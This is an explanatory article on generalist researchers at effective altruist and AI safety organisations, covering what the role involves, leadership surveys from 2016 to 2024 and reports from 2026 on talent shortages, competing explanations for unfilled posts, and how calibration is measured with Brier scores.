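# Generalist researchers in AI safety and longtermist organisations: how scarce they are, and how they are chosen and trained

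## What a generalist researcher does

A generalist researcher answers broad questions by combining evidence from several fields, without specialising in any of them. The job title is used mainly in and around effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Organisations in the movement give away money or advise people and governments, and their decisions usually depend on questions too broad for one discipline.

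In the autumn of 2018, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker in San Francisco, gave one such question to job candidates on a three-month paid trial. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* reports that nearly all of the twelve candidates worked on the same large project, estimating the likely impact of Open Philanthropy's own farm animal welfare programme. The programme aimed in part to make fast-food chains and grocers take animal welfare more seriously.

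Suppose the programme funds a campaign, and a restaurant chain then pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The analyst has to find out whether the chain kept its pledge and judge whether it would have switched anyway, which takes some knowledge of the egg trade and of how companies respond to pressure. The analyst also needs animal science to estimate how much better hens live outside cages, and moral philosophy to compare that improvement with what else the money could have bought. The result has to be a number, or at least a range, that somebody can use when setting a budget.

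Open Philanthropy had no finished example to show the candidates, because much of the work was new to the organisation. Its annual update, *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, names impact evaluation as a function still to be developed. *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview with Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, describes a finished analysis of a smaller question in the same field, how cage-free housing compares with battery cages. The analyst finds the literature, picks out the best papers and looks for their weaknesses, then writes up the work so that every reader can see the conclusion, the reasons for it and the main weak points. For a proposed grant, Open Philanthropy also wanted a section with the best argument against making it.

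### The definition

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, surveyed leaders at 17 organisations and found that they most wanted generalist research ability and good judgement. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) calls both phrases "frustratingly vague" and tries to define the skill through four abilities: synthesising many types of information, turning the result into a practical recommendation, holding that recommendation with neither too much nor too little confidence, and explaining the reasoning so that others can check it.

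Each of the four requirements excludes some people. A scholar who only summarises forty papers on hen housing has made no recommendation. A pundit may make many recommendations but express the same certainty about all of them. An experienced grantmaker may have excellent hunches but be unable to explain to a colleague what they are based on.

The last two abilities relate to *calibration* and *reasoning transparency*. A well-calibrated person's stated confidence matches how often they are right, so about 80% of the claims they hold at 80% confidence turn out true. Karnofsky told Wiblin that such a person may know little about the Middle East or an election and still know how likely they are to be wrong. Reasoning transparency means writing so that readers can see what supports each claim and how confident the author is.

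The 2017 definition doesn't clearly distinguish generalist researchers from people in other roles. 80,000 Hours gave its respondents separate entries for generalist researchers and for people with good calibration, wide knowledge and a sense of what matters, but it explained both with the same four abilities. A good manager needs most of them too. The work counts as research because of what it produces, which Karnofsky described more precisely to prospective applicants. One of them was puzzled that the analyst's job seemed to range from reviews of epidemiology to population ethics (the ethics of choices that affect how many people will exist) to following up on organisations that had received grants. Karnofsky replied in *Hi, I'm Holden Karnofsky. AMA about jobs at Open Philanthropy* that the common thread is the attempt to deliver an "informative, well-calibrated answer to an action-relevant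 question". Analysts do this largely by talking to knowledgeable people and by criticising evidence and arguments.

The daily work is done at a desk, often alone. Analysts read, write and meet one to one with their manager. Karnofsky counted the lack of camaraderie among the job's weaknesses and warned that Open Philanthropy would sometimes abandon a project after a great deal of effort because it no longer looked valuable.

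The work can still influence how a lot of money is spent. Open Philanthropy gave three examples in its session with applicants. Studies of the history of philanthropy led it to take on harder problems over longer periods. It chose pandemics and advanced AI as focus areas based on quick surveys of several global catastrophic risks, and by then had made more than $80 million in grants in those areas. Research on moral patienthood, the question of which beings' interests count morally, led to more than $6 million for fish welfare. Open Philanthropy chose these examples for people it hoped to recruit, and they don't show whether the conclusions were right.

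### The employers

Many organisations that hire generalist researchers hold some form of *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Much of their work now concerns *AI safety*, meaning research and policy intended to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. The organisations fall into roughly four kinds.

Grantmakers use generalists to decide which problems deserve money and to investigate particular grants. The main example is Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. In the newsletter that announced the new name, Klemin listed a short investigation of hepatitis D by a member of the team that compares causes in global health. The goals were to estimate how much disease the virus causes, learn what stands in the way of reducing it, and find things worth funding.

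Research institutes publish answers for others to use, and some, including Rethink Priorities, take money from grantmakers to do so. In March 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $200,000 over two years for Rethink Priorities' work on farm animals, including the effectiveness of corporate campaigns, much the same topic that the trial candidates had researched a few months earlier. The institute grew from two people in 2018 to more than 60 staff, according to its announcement of a change of chief executive, and was still running projects and public seminars in August 2026. The University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, an employer that appears often in the older sources, in April 2024. Forethought, a smaller research group also in Oxford, was working in 2025 on how society could manage a rapid transition to advanced AI.

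Think tanks direct their answers at governments. Rethink Priorities sponsors one, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Career advisers have to decide which problems they think are most pressing before they can tell anyone where to work. 80,000 Hours has largely settled on AI. Almost everything in its November 2026 newsletter archive is about AI, and in one headline it tells readers to spend 2027 working on AI safety (80,000 Hours, 2026).

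### Why these employers want breadth

Rethink Priorities (2024) describes the central question of effective altruism as how best to spend limited altruistic resources. Answering it means comparing things that have very little in common. Coefficient Giving's largest-ever grant, made in August 2026, pays for mosquito-net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient Giving also invests in AI and biosecurity. A malaria specialist can say which nets to buy, and a virologist can say which laboratories need better safeguards, but neither's training is enough to decide how much money each area should get.

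At Open Philanthropy in 2018, programme officers, each an expert in one cause, made most of the grants, while generalists worked mainly on choosing causes and setting priorities between them. The division was not strict. A few early analysts had already moved into AI strategy or biosecurity, and Karnofsky wanted new generalists partly because the existing ones were specialising.

One way to compare unlike options is to put them on a common scale, and a recent example shows how many kinds of knowledge that takes. Zvi (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, reprints a fundraising letter that quotes Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving on the Jones Act, the American law that reserves shipping between US ports for American vessels. Coefficient Giving's global health and wellbeing teams require every dollar they spend to produce at least 1,000 units of benefit on the organisation's own scale. On that basis,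 Matthews reckons, they would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the Act ten years early. The arithmetic runs as follows:

- $1.7 million × 1,000 = 1.7 billion units of benefit, for a 1% chance of early repeal
- 1.7 billion ÷ 0.01 = 170 billion units, the implied value of early repeal itself

An economist can estimate how many voyages the law prevents. Deciding whether a campaign would give repeal a one-in-a-hundred chance takes political judgement, and a century of failed attempts at repeal is discouraging. Comparing a shipping reform with a vaccine also requires ethical choices about whose gains count and by how much.

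People can reach very different results when they make such comparisons. When 80,000 Hours asked the leaders in its 2017 survey to rate four charitable funds against one another, individual views varied over five orders of magnitude. The leaders' broad knowledge had not produced agreement, which could be a reason to doubt such comparisons altogether. It is at least a reason to write down the reasoning, so that others can find the assumption behind the disagreement.

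Some questions don't clearly belong to any one specialty. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) begins with the possibility that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and asks how exposed AI safety funding would be, given that many of the donors hold their wealth in AI. Answering this requires knowledge of corporate finance, a forecast of the technology, and some acquaintance with a small circle of philanthropists.

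Karnofsky came to think that academic careers reward new insights and methods, and give little credit for pulling together existing studies to say what someone should do. He had once thought universities were the natural home for this sort of inquiry. His main example was a review by David Roodman, whom Open Philanthropy had asked to check whether cutting imprisonment in the United States would raise crime. Roodman tried to replicate the most prestigious studies and found fatal flaws in about half of them. His best estimate was that, at current levels, imprisoning fewer people would have no effect on crime, which differed from what the studies' abstracts suggested. Several journals rejected the paper, in Karnofsky's view because it contained nothing that academics would consider new.

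Wiblin objected that researchers in nutrition and psychology publish practical answers all the time. Karnofsky agreed that there are exceptions, but said this work has low prestige and is often badly done, and that good critical reviews of it are rarer still. His account goes too far as a general description of universities. Cochrane has run an organised system of medical evidence reviews since the 1990s, and one rejected paper, described by the man whose organisation commissioned it, is weak evidence. It is more plausible to claim only that a question can easily go unanswered when it isn't novel to researchers in any discipline and no government or company is paying for an answer.

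Academic standards of thoroughness also fit this work badly. One of Karnofsky's colleagues told applicants that Open Philanthropy tries to inform its decisions with as little effort as possible, and is less thorough where more care wouldn't change the conclusion. This approach is based on the *value of information*, which is how much answering a question before making a decision improves the decision's expected result.

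Demand for comparisons across causes may well rise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has listed on the stock market, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Rethink Priorities' *2026 Funding Opportunities* (2025) announced an interdisciplinary hub for work across causes, and the organisation told supporters it was preparing comparisons of animal welfare, global health and longtermist work for donors new to effective giving. It is hard to guess how much of the new money will be given on the basis of anyone's analysis.

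### Three meanings of "generalist"

The sources use similar terms for people who do quite different things, and a reader who treats these terms as interchangeable will misread most of the evidence about shortages.

The generalist researcher described so far takes a question that is broad but has a recognisable kind of answer. Everyone can see roughly what an estimate of the farm animal programme's impact would look like, for example, even if nobody has made one. Carrick Flynn, who recruited for the Future of Humanity Institute, coined the term *disentanglement research* for a different kind of work, in areas where "the core concepts, questions, and methodologies are under-defined" (Flynn, 2017, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*). His model was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and his topics included how arms races over AI might develop and whether one power or several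 would end up holding the technology. This work often succeeds by producing a clearer question, which an economist or a lawyer can then take up. Flynn thought, from personal experience, that the aptitude was rare and not strongly tied to other talents. His post is now labelled "No longer endorsed".

*Generalist staff* work outside research, running programmes, managing operations, building up the field or leading organisations. In 2017 the distinction between them and generalist researchers was clear. In the list of skills it gave its respondents, 80,000 Hours included "Generalist researchers" separately from management, operations and administration, and Flynn also separated operations from research.

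"Generalist" has since come to describe roles other than research. A later advertisement from Open Philanthropy's farm animal team, whose programme the 2018 candidates had evaluated, offered one post in "Generalist Grantmaking" and a separate one in "Modeling & Research". In April 2026 Topaz, agucova and Bates published *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, which lists programme managers, fieldbuilders, operators, organisational leaders, chiefs of staff and founders as generalists. That summer 27 people attended a residency in Berkeley for "AI safety generalists". *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes their projects, which included workshops for professionals entering the field, a shared directory of talent, stints as chief of staff at young organisations and some tool-building for researchers. Topaz and colleagues contrast generalists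 with researchers, so the shortage they report is not one of generalist researchers.

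## Deciding whether generalist researchers are the shortage

Most of the evidence that generalist researchers are scarce comes from surveys in which leaders of effective altruist organisations picked the skills they would need more of. The leaders wanted generalist researchers in every survey from 2016 to 2019. But their answers are a better guide to what they wanted than to what they couldn't get, because an employer can badly want a kind of worker and still find one easily. It is harder to establish whether generalist researchers were in short supply, and why.

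### What leaders asked for

80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) reports the answers of 16 organisations in August 2016. Ten were looking for generalist researchers, the most common answer, while seven were looking for web developers and seven for managers. In written comments, several respondents said that the wider community needed specialist researchers more than generalists. Their examples included economists, biologists and policy experts.

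In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked 38 people which skills their own organisation needed to attract and which they wanted to see more of in effective altruism as a whole, then added up the mentions across both questions. "Good calibration, wide knowledge and ability to work out what's important" came top with 41 mentions, and generalist researchers tied with management on 33. The order had changed a year later, in a survey with 37 respondents. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) gives operations 41 mentions, management 37 and generalist researchers 33.

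Leaders wanted generalist researchers for their own organisations much more than for the movement, but combining the totals from the two lists hides this difference.

| Survey | Respondents | Generalist researchers, for own organisation | Generalist researchers, for the whole movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 16 organisations | 10 organisations, first | open comments only; several preferred specialists |
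| 2017 | 38 people | 20 mentions, joint first | 13 mentions, joint sixth |
| 2018 | 37 people | 19 mentions, third | 14 mentions, joint sixth |
| 2019 | 33 people | 9.4% of mentions, first | behind policy and management |
| 2024 | 25 people | no such question | not among the skills that stood out |

The pattern was reversed for government and policy experts. In 2018 only seven respondents wanted them for their own organisation, but 23 thought the movement needed more of them, the highest figure on that list. Many of the respondents worked for grantmakers, research institutes and career advisers, the main employers of generalist researchers, which would explain the difference. The surveys are therefore much stronger evidence that these employers wanted generalists than that generalists were what effective altruism lacked most.

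The 2019 figures come from Rethink Charity (2019), which ran the annual survey of effective altruists and compared its results with the leaders' answers. For the leaders' own organisations, generalist researchers (9.4%) were only just ahead of operations (8.9%) and management (7.8%). These are shares of all mentions, so the share of leaders who wanted a generalist could be higher than 9.4%.

The format changed again in 2024, when Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders who work on the movement's overall direction. They rated skills from 1 to 7 by how valuable each would be to recruit for over the next five years. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8 and philosophical training 3.0. The skills that stood out were leadership, management, government and policy expertise, and media or public engagement, and no kind of research was among them.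 In a separate question about traits, good judgement was among the most highly rated, along with altruism and honesty, while analytical intelligence was rated lower.

### Why the rankings don't line up

The survey questions changed too much between 2017 and 2024 for the table to show that generalist research lost importance.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours replaced the winning option of 2017 with several narrower ones: the drive to work out what matters most and set priorities (25 mentions), forecasting ability of the kind the psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied (12), and broad general knowledge (9). Together these received 46 mentions, compared with 41 for the old option, but that doesn't show that demand rose, because one person could now pick two or three of them. Operations came first in 2018 partly because its strongest competitor had been split up. Support for operations also rose, from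 23 mentions to 41, but there is no reason to think that demand for good judgement fell.

Counting mentions can also overstate how many leaders chose generalist researchers, because a leader who picked them for both lists counted twice. The 33 mentions in 2018 could have come from anywhere between 19 and 33 people.

The 2024 survey asked only about the movement as a whole, and generalist researchers had always ranked lower on that question than when leaders were asked about their own organisations. A leader could have ticked generalist researchers for her own organisation in 2018 and given research a middling score in 2024 without changing her views.

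A more basic problem with asking what an organisation will "need more of" is that a research institute could truthfully tick the box whether it hired five generalists a year without difficulty or had searched for two years and found nobody. Respondents seem to have taken some account of supply, since philosophers came last in both 2017 and 2018, and 80,000 Hours attributed this to the community's glut of philosophy graduates. But nobody asked the leaders how many posts they had failed to fill.

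### Who answered

All of these surveys sampled small groups of invited people. Most of the 2017 and 2018 respondents were attending the EA Leaders Forum in Oakland. In 2018, four of the 37 worked at Open Philanthropy and three at 80,000 Hours, which ran the survey. Ten respondents worked on the long-term future, four on animal welfare and two on poverty. Most of the others did meta-research or worked on building the effective altruism movement. The sample left out large charities that effective altruists support, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, whose staffing needs are presumably quite different.

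80,000 Hours wrote that it was more confident in its 2017 and 2018 survey results because they were similar. But it had sent the second survey to the participants in the first, so many of the same people probably answered twice, the second time after the first year's results had been published and widely discussed. The agreement between the two years is therefore less reassuring than agreement between separate samples would be.

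In 2019 the organisers sent the survey to 56 people, and the 33 who replied again leaned strongly towards longtermism. In 2024, by contrast, the organisers chose attendees with branding and funding decisions in mind. They invited some because they worked in communications or fundraising, which may help explain the high scores for media skills. Rethink Priorities also sent a shorter survey to a wider set of organisations and received seven replies.

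### Supply in 2019

The best figure for supply comes from the 2019 survey of ordinary members of the movement. Rethink Charity asked respondents in which areas they had at least three years of work experience or graduate study. Of the 1,206 people who answered, 76 (6.3%) named generalist research, compared with 27.2% for software engineering, 17.7% for management and 10.9% for operations.

Generalist researchers were therefore first on the leaders' list for their own organisations and well down the list of what members had done. Rethink Charity warned that the two sets of percentages measure different things, since one counts leaders' mentions of a skill and the other counts people who have it. It thought comparing the rankings was reasonable if the share of members with a skill reflects how much importance they give it. On that basis, generalist research looked undersupplied, along with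 government experience and technical AI safety.

However, experience is a poor measure of who could do the job. A biologist or a management consultant might make an excellent generalist researcher but would have ticked a different box. The people most likely to report generalist research experience were those such organisations had already hired, and Rethink Charity did find more of it among current and former staff than among people hoping to join these organisations. A young occupation with few employers would be expected to produce a low figure even if hundreds of people had the ability. With so few employers, 76 could also be plenty, depending on the number of vacancies, which neither survey counted.

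### The value of a hire in donations

Several of the surveys were meant to put a dollar value on staff. The reasoning was that if a leader would turn down $1 million in donations to keep an employee, people must be harder to get than money.

In the first attempt, in 2016, twelve organisations estimated how much in donations would make them indifferent between hiring and not hiring their last hire. The median was $307,000 and the mean was $505,000. The question didn't specify whether the money would arrive once or every year. 80,000 Hours later allowed for this by dividing by four, the number of years it expected someone in their late twenties to stay in a job, so the median could be as low as $77,000 a year.

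In 2017 the question became more precise. Leaders had to state how much compensation they would need today if a typical recent hire had been unavailable, to them or to anyone else, for a further three years. In the 2018 version, the hire would stop working for anyone for the next three years. The median answer that year was $3 million for a senior hire and $450,000 for a junior one, and the means were $7.4 million and just over $1 million.

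The means are so much higher than the medians because there is no upper limit on such an answer, while nobody can go below zero. One reply in 2017 shows how much this can matter. 80,000 Hours gave the mean for a senior hire as $7.6 million, or $3.6 million without a single outlier. If 24 people answered, as the following year's write-up has it, the size of that one answer can be worked out:

- All 24 answers: 24 × $7.6 million = $182.4 million
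- The other 23: 23 × $3.6 million = $82.8 million
- The outlier: about $100 million

The median was $1 million, and it would have been the same if that person had written $10 million. Rethink Priorities prefers the mean, arguing that it better captures the total value of many hires. That would be a good reason if the largest answers were as reliable as the others, but respondents gave them in a few minutes, and a guess of $100 million affects the mean as much as a hundred answers of $1 million.

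None of these sums measures the value of generalist researchers specifically. 80,000 Hours listed the typical roles people had in mind in 2018: director of operations, director of research and chief executive or founder at the senior level, and research assistant, events organiser, administrator and web developer at the junior level. The figures also describe people the organisation had already chosen and trained, so they overstate the next applicant's value. 80,000 Hours added a warning in May 2019 that the precise numbers weren't a reliable guide for job seekers, funders or employers.

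Rethink Priorities split the question into three in 2024. Because the wording changed, the results give the misleading impression that the value of staff collapsed.

| What the leader had to imagine | Junior hire, mean | Senior hire, mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2018: a recent hire stops working for anyone for three years | $1,050,000 | $7,400,000 |
| 2024: the organisation gets its second choice instead of its first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
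| 2024: the post stays empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| 2024: someone with the same lifetime potential joins the movement | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The 2018 question was about an existing employee being unable to work anywhere for three years, with no allowance for a replacement. The first 2024 question is about a single hiring round and accounts for a replacement. The last covers an entire career, which is so different from the 2018 question that the similarity between their answers is mostly a coincidence.

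The comparison between first and second choice is the most relevant to scarcity. For the median respondent, an empty post was about five times as costly as hiring the runner-up in a junior role, and about four times as costly in a senior one. The typical second choice would therefore still have provided most of the value. If good candidates were extremely rare, losing the first choice would be almost as bad as having nobody. These figures again cover every kind of job, and respondents found the question difficult. Two of them commented afterwards that they had felt rushed. A member of the survey team replied that if the high valuations are misleading, he suspected social desirability more than confusion, since leaders may not like to put a low price on their colleagues.

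### Flynn's argument about AI strategy

The surveys record what leaders wanted but not why it might be hard to get. In 2017 Carrick Flynn, then a recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that a lack of people able to do disentanglement research was holding back almost everything else in that field.

Flynn used "AI strategy" to mean the study of how humanity can best manage the transition to a world with advanced AI. He thought its main questions were still too tangled for ordinary research methods, and that until somebody untangled them, nobody could tell which policies to support. He counted only three or four recommendations robust enough to give a government, including funding safety research and avoiding arms races. Lobbying for anything more specific was risky because laws are hard to reverse. People with policy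 skills therefore had to wait, however talented they were, but a little progress on the tangled questions could create work for dozens or hundreds of them.

One of his reviewers, Ben Garfinkel, gave the example of asking how AI might plausibly develop and how the policy implications of each scenario differ. Progress might be gradual, like that of industrial machinery, or it might jump suddenly to systems that surpass people at nearly everything. With a good list of scenarios, researchers could at least say, for example, that a policy would help in two of them and do harm in a third.

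Flynn thought the aptitude rare because he had tried this research and failed, and had watched people he considered much more capable than himself struggle with it. He found it easy to recognise good work once someone had finished it, but the only way he knew to predict who would produce it was to look at who had done so before. Some of the reviewers he thanked questioned how central this work was, and the main dispute was over how many well-defined questions remained that ordinary researchers could already answer.

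The most damaging reply came from a reader with experience of medicine. He argued that AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, which are complex institutions that have to be studied from the bottom up. He said that ten clever effective altruists theorising about the medical establishment would "hallucinate some nonsense" that an experienced insider could refute in minutes. If he was right, AI strategy was short of people who had worked inside the relevant institutions, and looking for gifted theorists would be a mistake. Another reader objected to waiting, arguing that China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier and Washington think tanks were hiring, so people who had thought less about it would make policy anyway.

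Flynn claims that good work is easy to recognise and that good researchers are hard to find, and these claims are in some tension. A third reader pointed this out and proposed asking people to write a page or two on an under-defined question. Most bad answers would be easy to spot within a paragraph or two, and many people would write an essay like this for fun. A short essay might not predict how well someone would do months of independent research, but a skill can seem rarer than it is when nobody has tried to test for it.

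The label "No longer endorsed" doesn't show which part of the argument Flynn gave up, and readers can't take the post as his current view. It is still useful as a clear statement of the rare-talent view from someone who was doing the hiring. But it is poor evidence about generalist researchers as a whole, who mostly work on better-defined questions.

### Talent or the capacity to vet it

By 2019 the claim that effective altruism was short of talent was hard to reconcile with job seekers' experience. In that year's survey of members, Rethink Charity found 607 people who had applied for a job at an effective altruist organisation, or planned to, but had never worked at one, and 207 who currently did. When asked what stopped them from becoming more involved, 23% of respondents said it was too hard to get such a job. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a note to its older surveys admitting that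 its use of "talent gaps" had caused confusion. It now thought it more useful to name the specific skills missing from work on particular problems.

Some argued that many applicants lacked the required skills, so there could be a shortage even when many people applied. Others argued that enough capable people had already applied, but organisations lacked the staff time to identify and train them. A leader had already made the second argument to 80,000 Hours in 2017, writing that the bottleneck was "coming to trust and train people" more than a lack of people who could eventually do the work. Open Philanthropy's experience also supported this argument. After its 2018 recruitment, it reported that it could neither properly assess nor deploy all of its strong applicants.

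Leaders' self-ratings can't show whether generalist researchers are the shortage. In 2018, leaders rated themselves 2.8 out of 4 for talent constraints and 1.5 for funding constraints. An organisation could rate itself as highly talent-constrained because it had nobody suitable to hire, or because it had forty promising applicants and no one free to read their work.

Two other survey answers help a little more. In 2016 management teams reported spending 9% of their time on hiring and 12% on fundraising, even though they considered themselves shorter of people than of money. 80,000 Hours suggested that the right candidates might not exist, that organisations might be neglecting recruitment, or that leaders might be busy keeping the staff they had. If the vetting argument is right, we would expect organisations to neglect recruitment. But in 2017 leaders told 80,000 Hours that doubling their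 pool of applicants, adjusted for quality, would let them do 48% more good on average, against 36% from doubling their funding. If vetting had been the only limit, more applicants would not have helped. The leaders evidently believed they would find better people among the extra applicants, although 80,000 Hours cautioned that respondents may have interpreted the doubling quite differently.

### The reports of 2026

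The recent evidence is about AI safety, and most of it divides staff into researchers and everyone else. Nobody seems to have published a count of demand for generalist researchers specifically since 2019.

The organisers of the Generator Residency, a Berkeley programme for generalist staff, wrote in April 2026 that research postings attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other postings often drew hundreds of applicants, of whom between zero and five met the core requirements. Their evidence was two years of running talent programmes, about 30 conversations with senior leaders, and anecdotes from organisations they chose not to name. They made the claim in the post that launched the residency, which was meant to solve the problem they described. The claim may still be true, but nobody outside those organisations can check the numbers.

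MATS Research, which runs a large training programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It found that there were many talented junior researchers but very few senior people able to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality suffers, even if there is money for more. Organisations therefore hire almost exclusively people who need little supervision, and look for them through trusted colleagues who have worked with them directly. Several larger organisations couldn't hire because of internal limits on headcount.

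The interviewees also described research taste, the ability to pick promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. This sounds much like the judgement that topped the 2017 survey. MATS Research calls it perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Most of the technical organisations also expected to value people who create new lines of research more highly within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine experiments.

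MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions. Most of the interviews were on the technical side and fewer were in governance, where a generalist researcher is more likely to work. MATS has an interest in how employers see its trainees, though the finding isn't especially flattering to a programme that produces junior researchers. When a reader asked whether anyone had checked how well MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had held up, the reply was that nobody had done so formally.

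*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which compiles what organisations have published about hiring over roughly three years, also finds that research managers and other senior staff are scarce. It can't count as independent confirmation because, as it acknowledges, it relies heavily on MATS and on a few people who publish a lot. Research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet some take fewer people than they have room for. The paper found surprisingly little public information about what governance organisations need, but some unpublished data suggested that they want people who combine technical understanding with knowledge of policy, which is one form of the breadth this work requires.

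### Five explanations

Posts for generalist researchers could stay open despite long lists of applicants for at least five reasons. These reasons overlap, but each would look different to an employer.

If *low pay* were the main cause, candidates would turn down offers, and higher salaries would quickly fill the posts. 80,000 Hours asked the leaders who felt the talent shortage most how they would use more money to attract people, and few expected higher salaries to help much. One guessed that a 50% rise would win over about one candidate in ten and increase total costs by 30%, because existing staff would need the same rise. On those guesses, an organisation that spends $2 million and makes five offers a year would spend an extra $600,000 a year to gain one more hire every two years, or $1.2 million per hire. That is more than the 2018 median valuation of a junior hire ($450,000) but less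 than that of a senior hire ($3 million). So either pay should have risen for senior staff or the leaders didn't quite believe their own valuations. Pay may matter more for experienced professionals than these answers suggest, because employers never hear from people who didn't apply because of the salary, but it can't explain why so many people who did apply were turned away.

If the shortage came from a *rare aptitude*, employers would see long lists of applicants with almost nobody worth hiring, and a steep drop from the first choice to the second. Money and training would make little difference. One leader took this view in 2017, saying of qualified people, "They just don't really exist." The later evidence mostly goes against it. In 2024 the typical runner-up was worth most of what the first choice was worth, and in 2026 research posts reportedly drew dozens of qualified people. Those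 findings also cover other jobs, so they don't rule out that the best generalist researchers are rare. Rare aptitude is a more convincing explanation for the small group who can find a new direction for a whole field, the people Flynn was looking for, than for those who can produce a sound estimate of what a grant achieved.

If the trouble is *ill-defined work*, we would expect employers to struggle to describe the person they want, and good researchers to flounder once hired. Two comments from leaders fit this. One asked 80,000 Hours in 2017 to "help me figure out who I need to hire", and another in 2019 described open-ended work in which it was hard to find the right path regardless of the talent or money available. This is thin evidence, and nobody has reported what happened to hiring after an organisation clarified its agenda. The remedy would differ from that for a shortage of rare aptitude,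 because one person who defined the questions well could make room for many ordinary researchers.

*Narrow recruitment* would mean that suitable people exist whom the organisations never see or don't recognise. In 2016 employers frequently told 80,000 Hours that they heavily emphasised involvement in effective altruism. Two years later they reported that their decisions depended mostly on general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgement, and much less on involvement in the movement. MATS found that organisations rely on trusted references, which would also shut out strangers. A reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* objected to its statement that there are almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety, pointing out that the environmental movement has been organising people for more than a century. Another complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the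 United States, Britain and the EU. The first objection concerns generalist staff and may not apply to research. One test would be a hiring round that recruited heavily among, say, government analysts and medical reviewers and compared them blind with the usual applicants.

*Too few research managers* fits more of the evidence than the other explanations. If it is right, employers should turn away juniors they think well of, senior posts should be the hardest to fill, and people who can work alone should be hired first. The MATS interviews describe all three. Leaders were also making this complaint before the current interest in AI. In 2018 one asked for "senior figures to mentor junior people", and in 2019 another wrote that the organisation could hire more researchers if it could offer them better supervision. When leaders in 2019 added limits in their own words, they most often named management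 and onboarding capacity.

A shortage of people who can turn promising applicants into reliable researchers would also explain why talent seems scarce even though application rounds are crowded. Vague research questions make the problem worse, because junior researchers need much more guidance on them. However, the evidence comes almost entirely from employers, and a lack of supervisors is more comfortable to admit to an interviewer than poor selection or low pay. If this explanation is correct, an organisation that gains a good research manager should soon be able to fill several junior posts from applicants it already has.

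## Measuring and improving calibration

Calibration is the easiest part of good judgement to measure. A researcher who attaches a probability to each important claim can later count how many came true, and a manager can do the same for a whole team in a spreadsheet. But employers usually want to know whether they can trust the researcher on questions that nobody will be able to check for decades, which is harder to measure.

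### Calibration and resolution

A researcher can make well-calibrated forecasts while knowing only the *base rate*, the share of similar cases in which the event happens. Suppose half of a funder's grantees reach their first milestone on time. An analyst who writes "50%" beside every grantee will be almost perfectly calibrated in the long run, but her forecasts won't help anyone decide which grant to make.

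A forecaster can be calibrated but lack *resolution*, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, explains the difference with an imaginary stock market in which half of all shares rise each month. An investor who gives every share a 50% chance of rising is calibrated but earns nothing. If she can pick out shares that have a 60% chance, she will make money, and at 80% she will make more.

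### The Brier score

The Brier score measures calibration and resolution together. For each claim, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the claim was true or 0 if it was false, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability given to claim i, and yᵢ is 1 or 0. A lower score is better. Someone who is always certain scores 0 if they are always right and 1 if they are always wrong, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

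Suppose a researcher makes ten claims at 80% confidence and six turn out to be true:

- Six true claims: 6 × (0.8 − 1)² = 0.24
- Four false claims: 4 × (0.8 − 0)² = 2.56
- Brier score: 2.80 ÷ 10 = 0.28

If she had held the same ten claims at 60%, she would have done better:

- Six true claims: 6 × (0.6 − 1)² = 0.96
- Four false claims: 4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 1.44
- Brier score: 2.40 ÷ 10 = 0.24

The difference, 0.04, is the square of her 20-point overconfidence (0.2²). With an error of five points, the difference would have been only 0.0025 (0.05²).

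She can't get below 0.24 while she gives all ten claims the same probability. Suppose she had instead given 80% to five of them, four of which came true, and 40% to the other five, two of which came true. She would still be perfectly calibrated, but her score would fall to 0.20 because she had partly separated the true claims from the false ones.

The general relationship is:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

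Uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is the base rate, so it depends only on the questions. If 95% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster can score 0.05 by saying 95% every time. Comparing the Brier scores of two people who answered different questions can therefore be very misleading.

### A practice routine

Trivia questions give the fastest feedback. The learner answers a question such as whether Lima is further south than Nairobi, writes down a confidence between 50% and 100%, and looks up the answer. A hundred questions, which take an evening or two, are enough to reveal severe overconfidence. Open Philanthropy commissioned a training game of this kind for its staff and planned to release it to the public. It expected the game to improve calibration much more than resolution.

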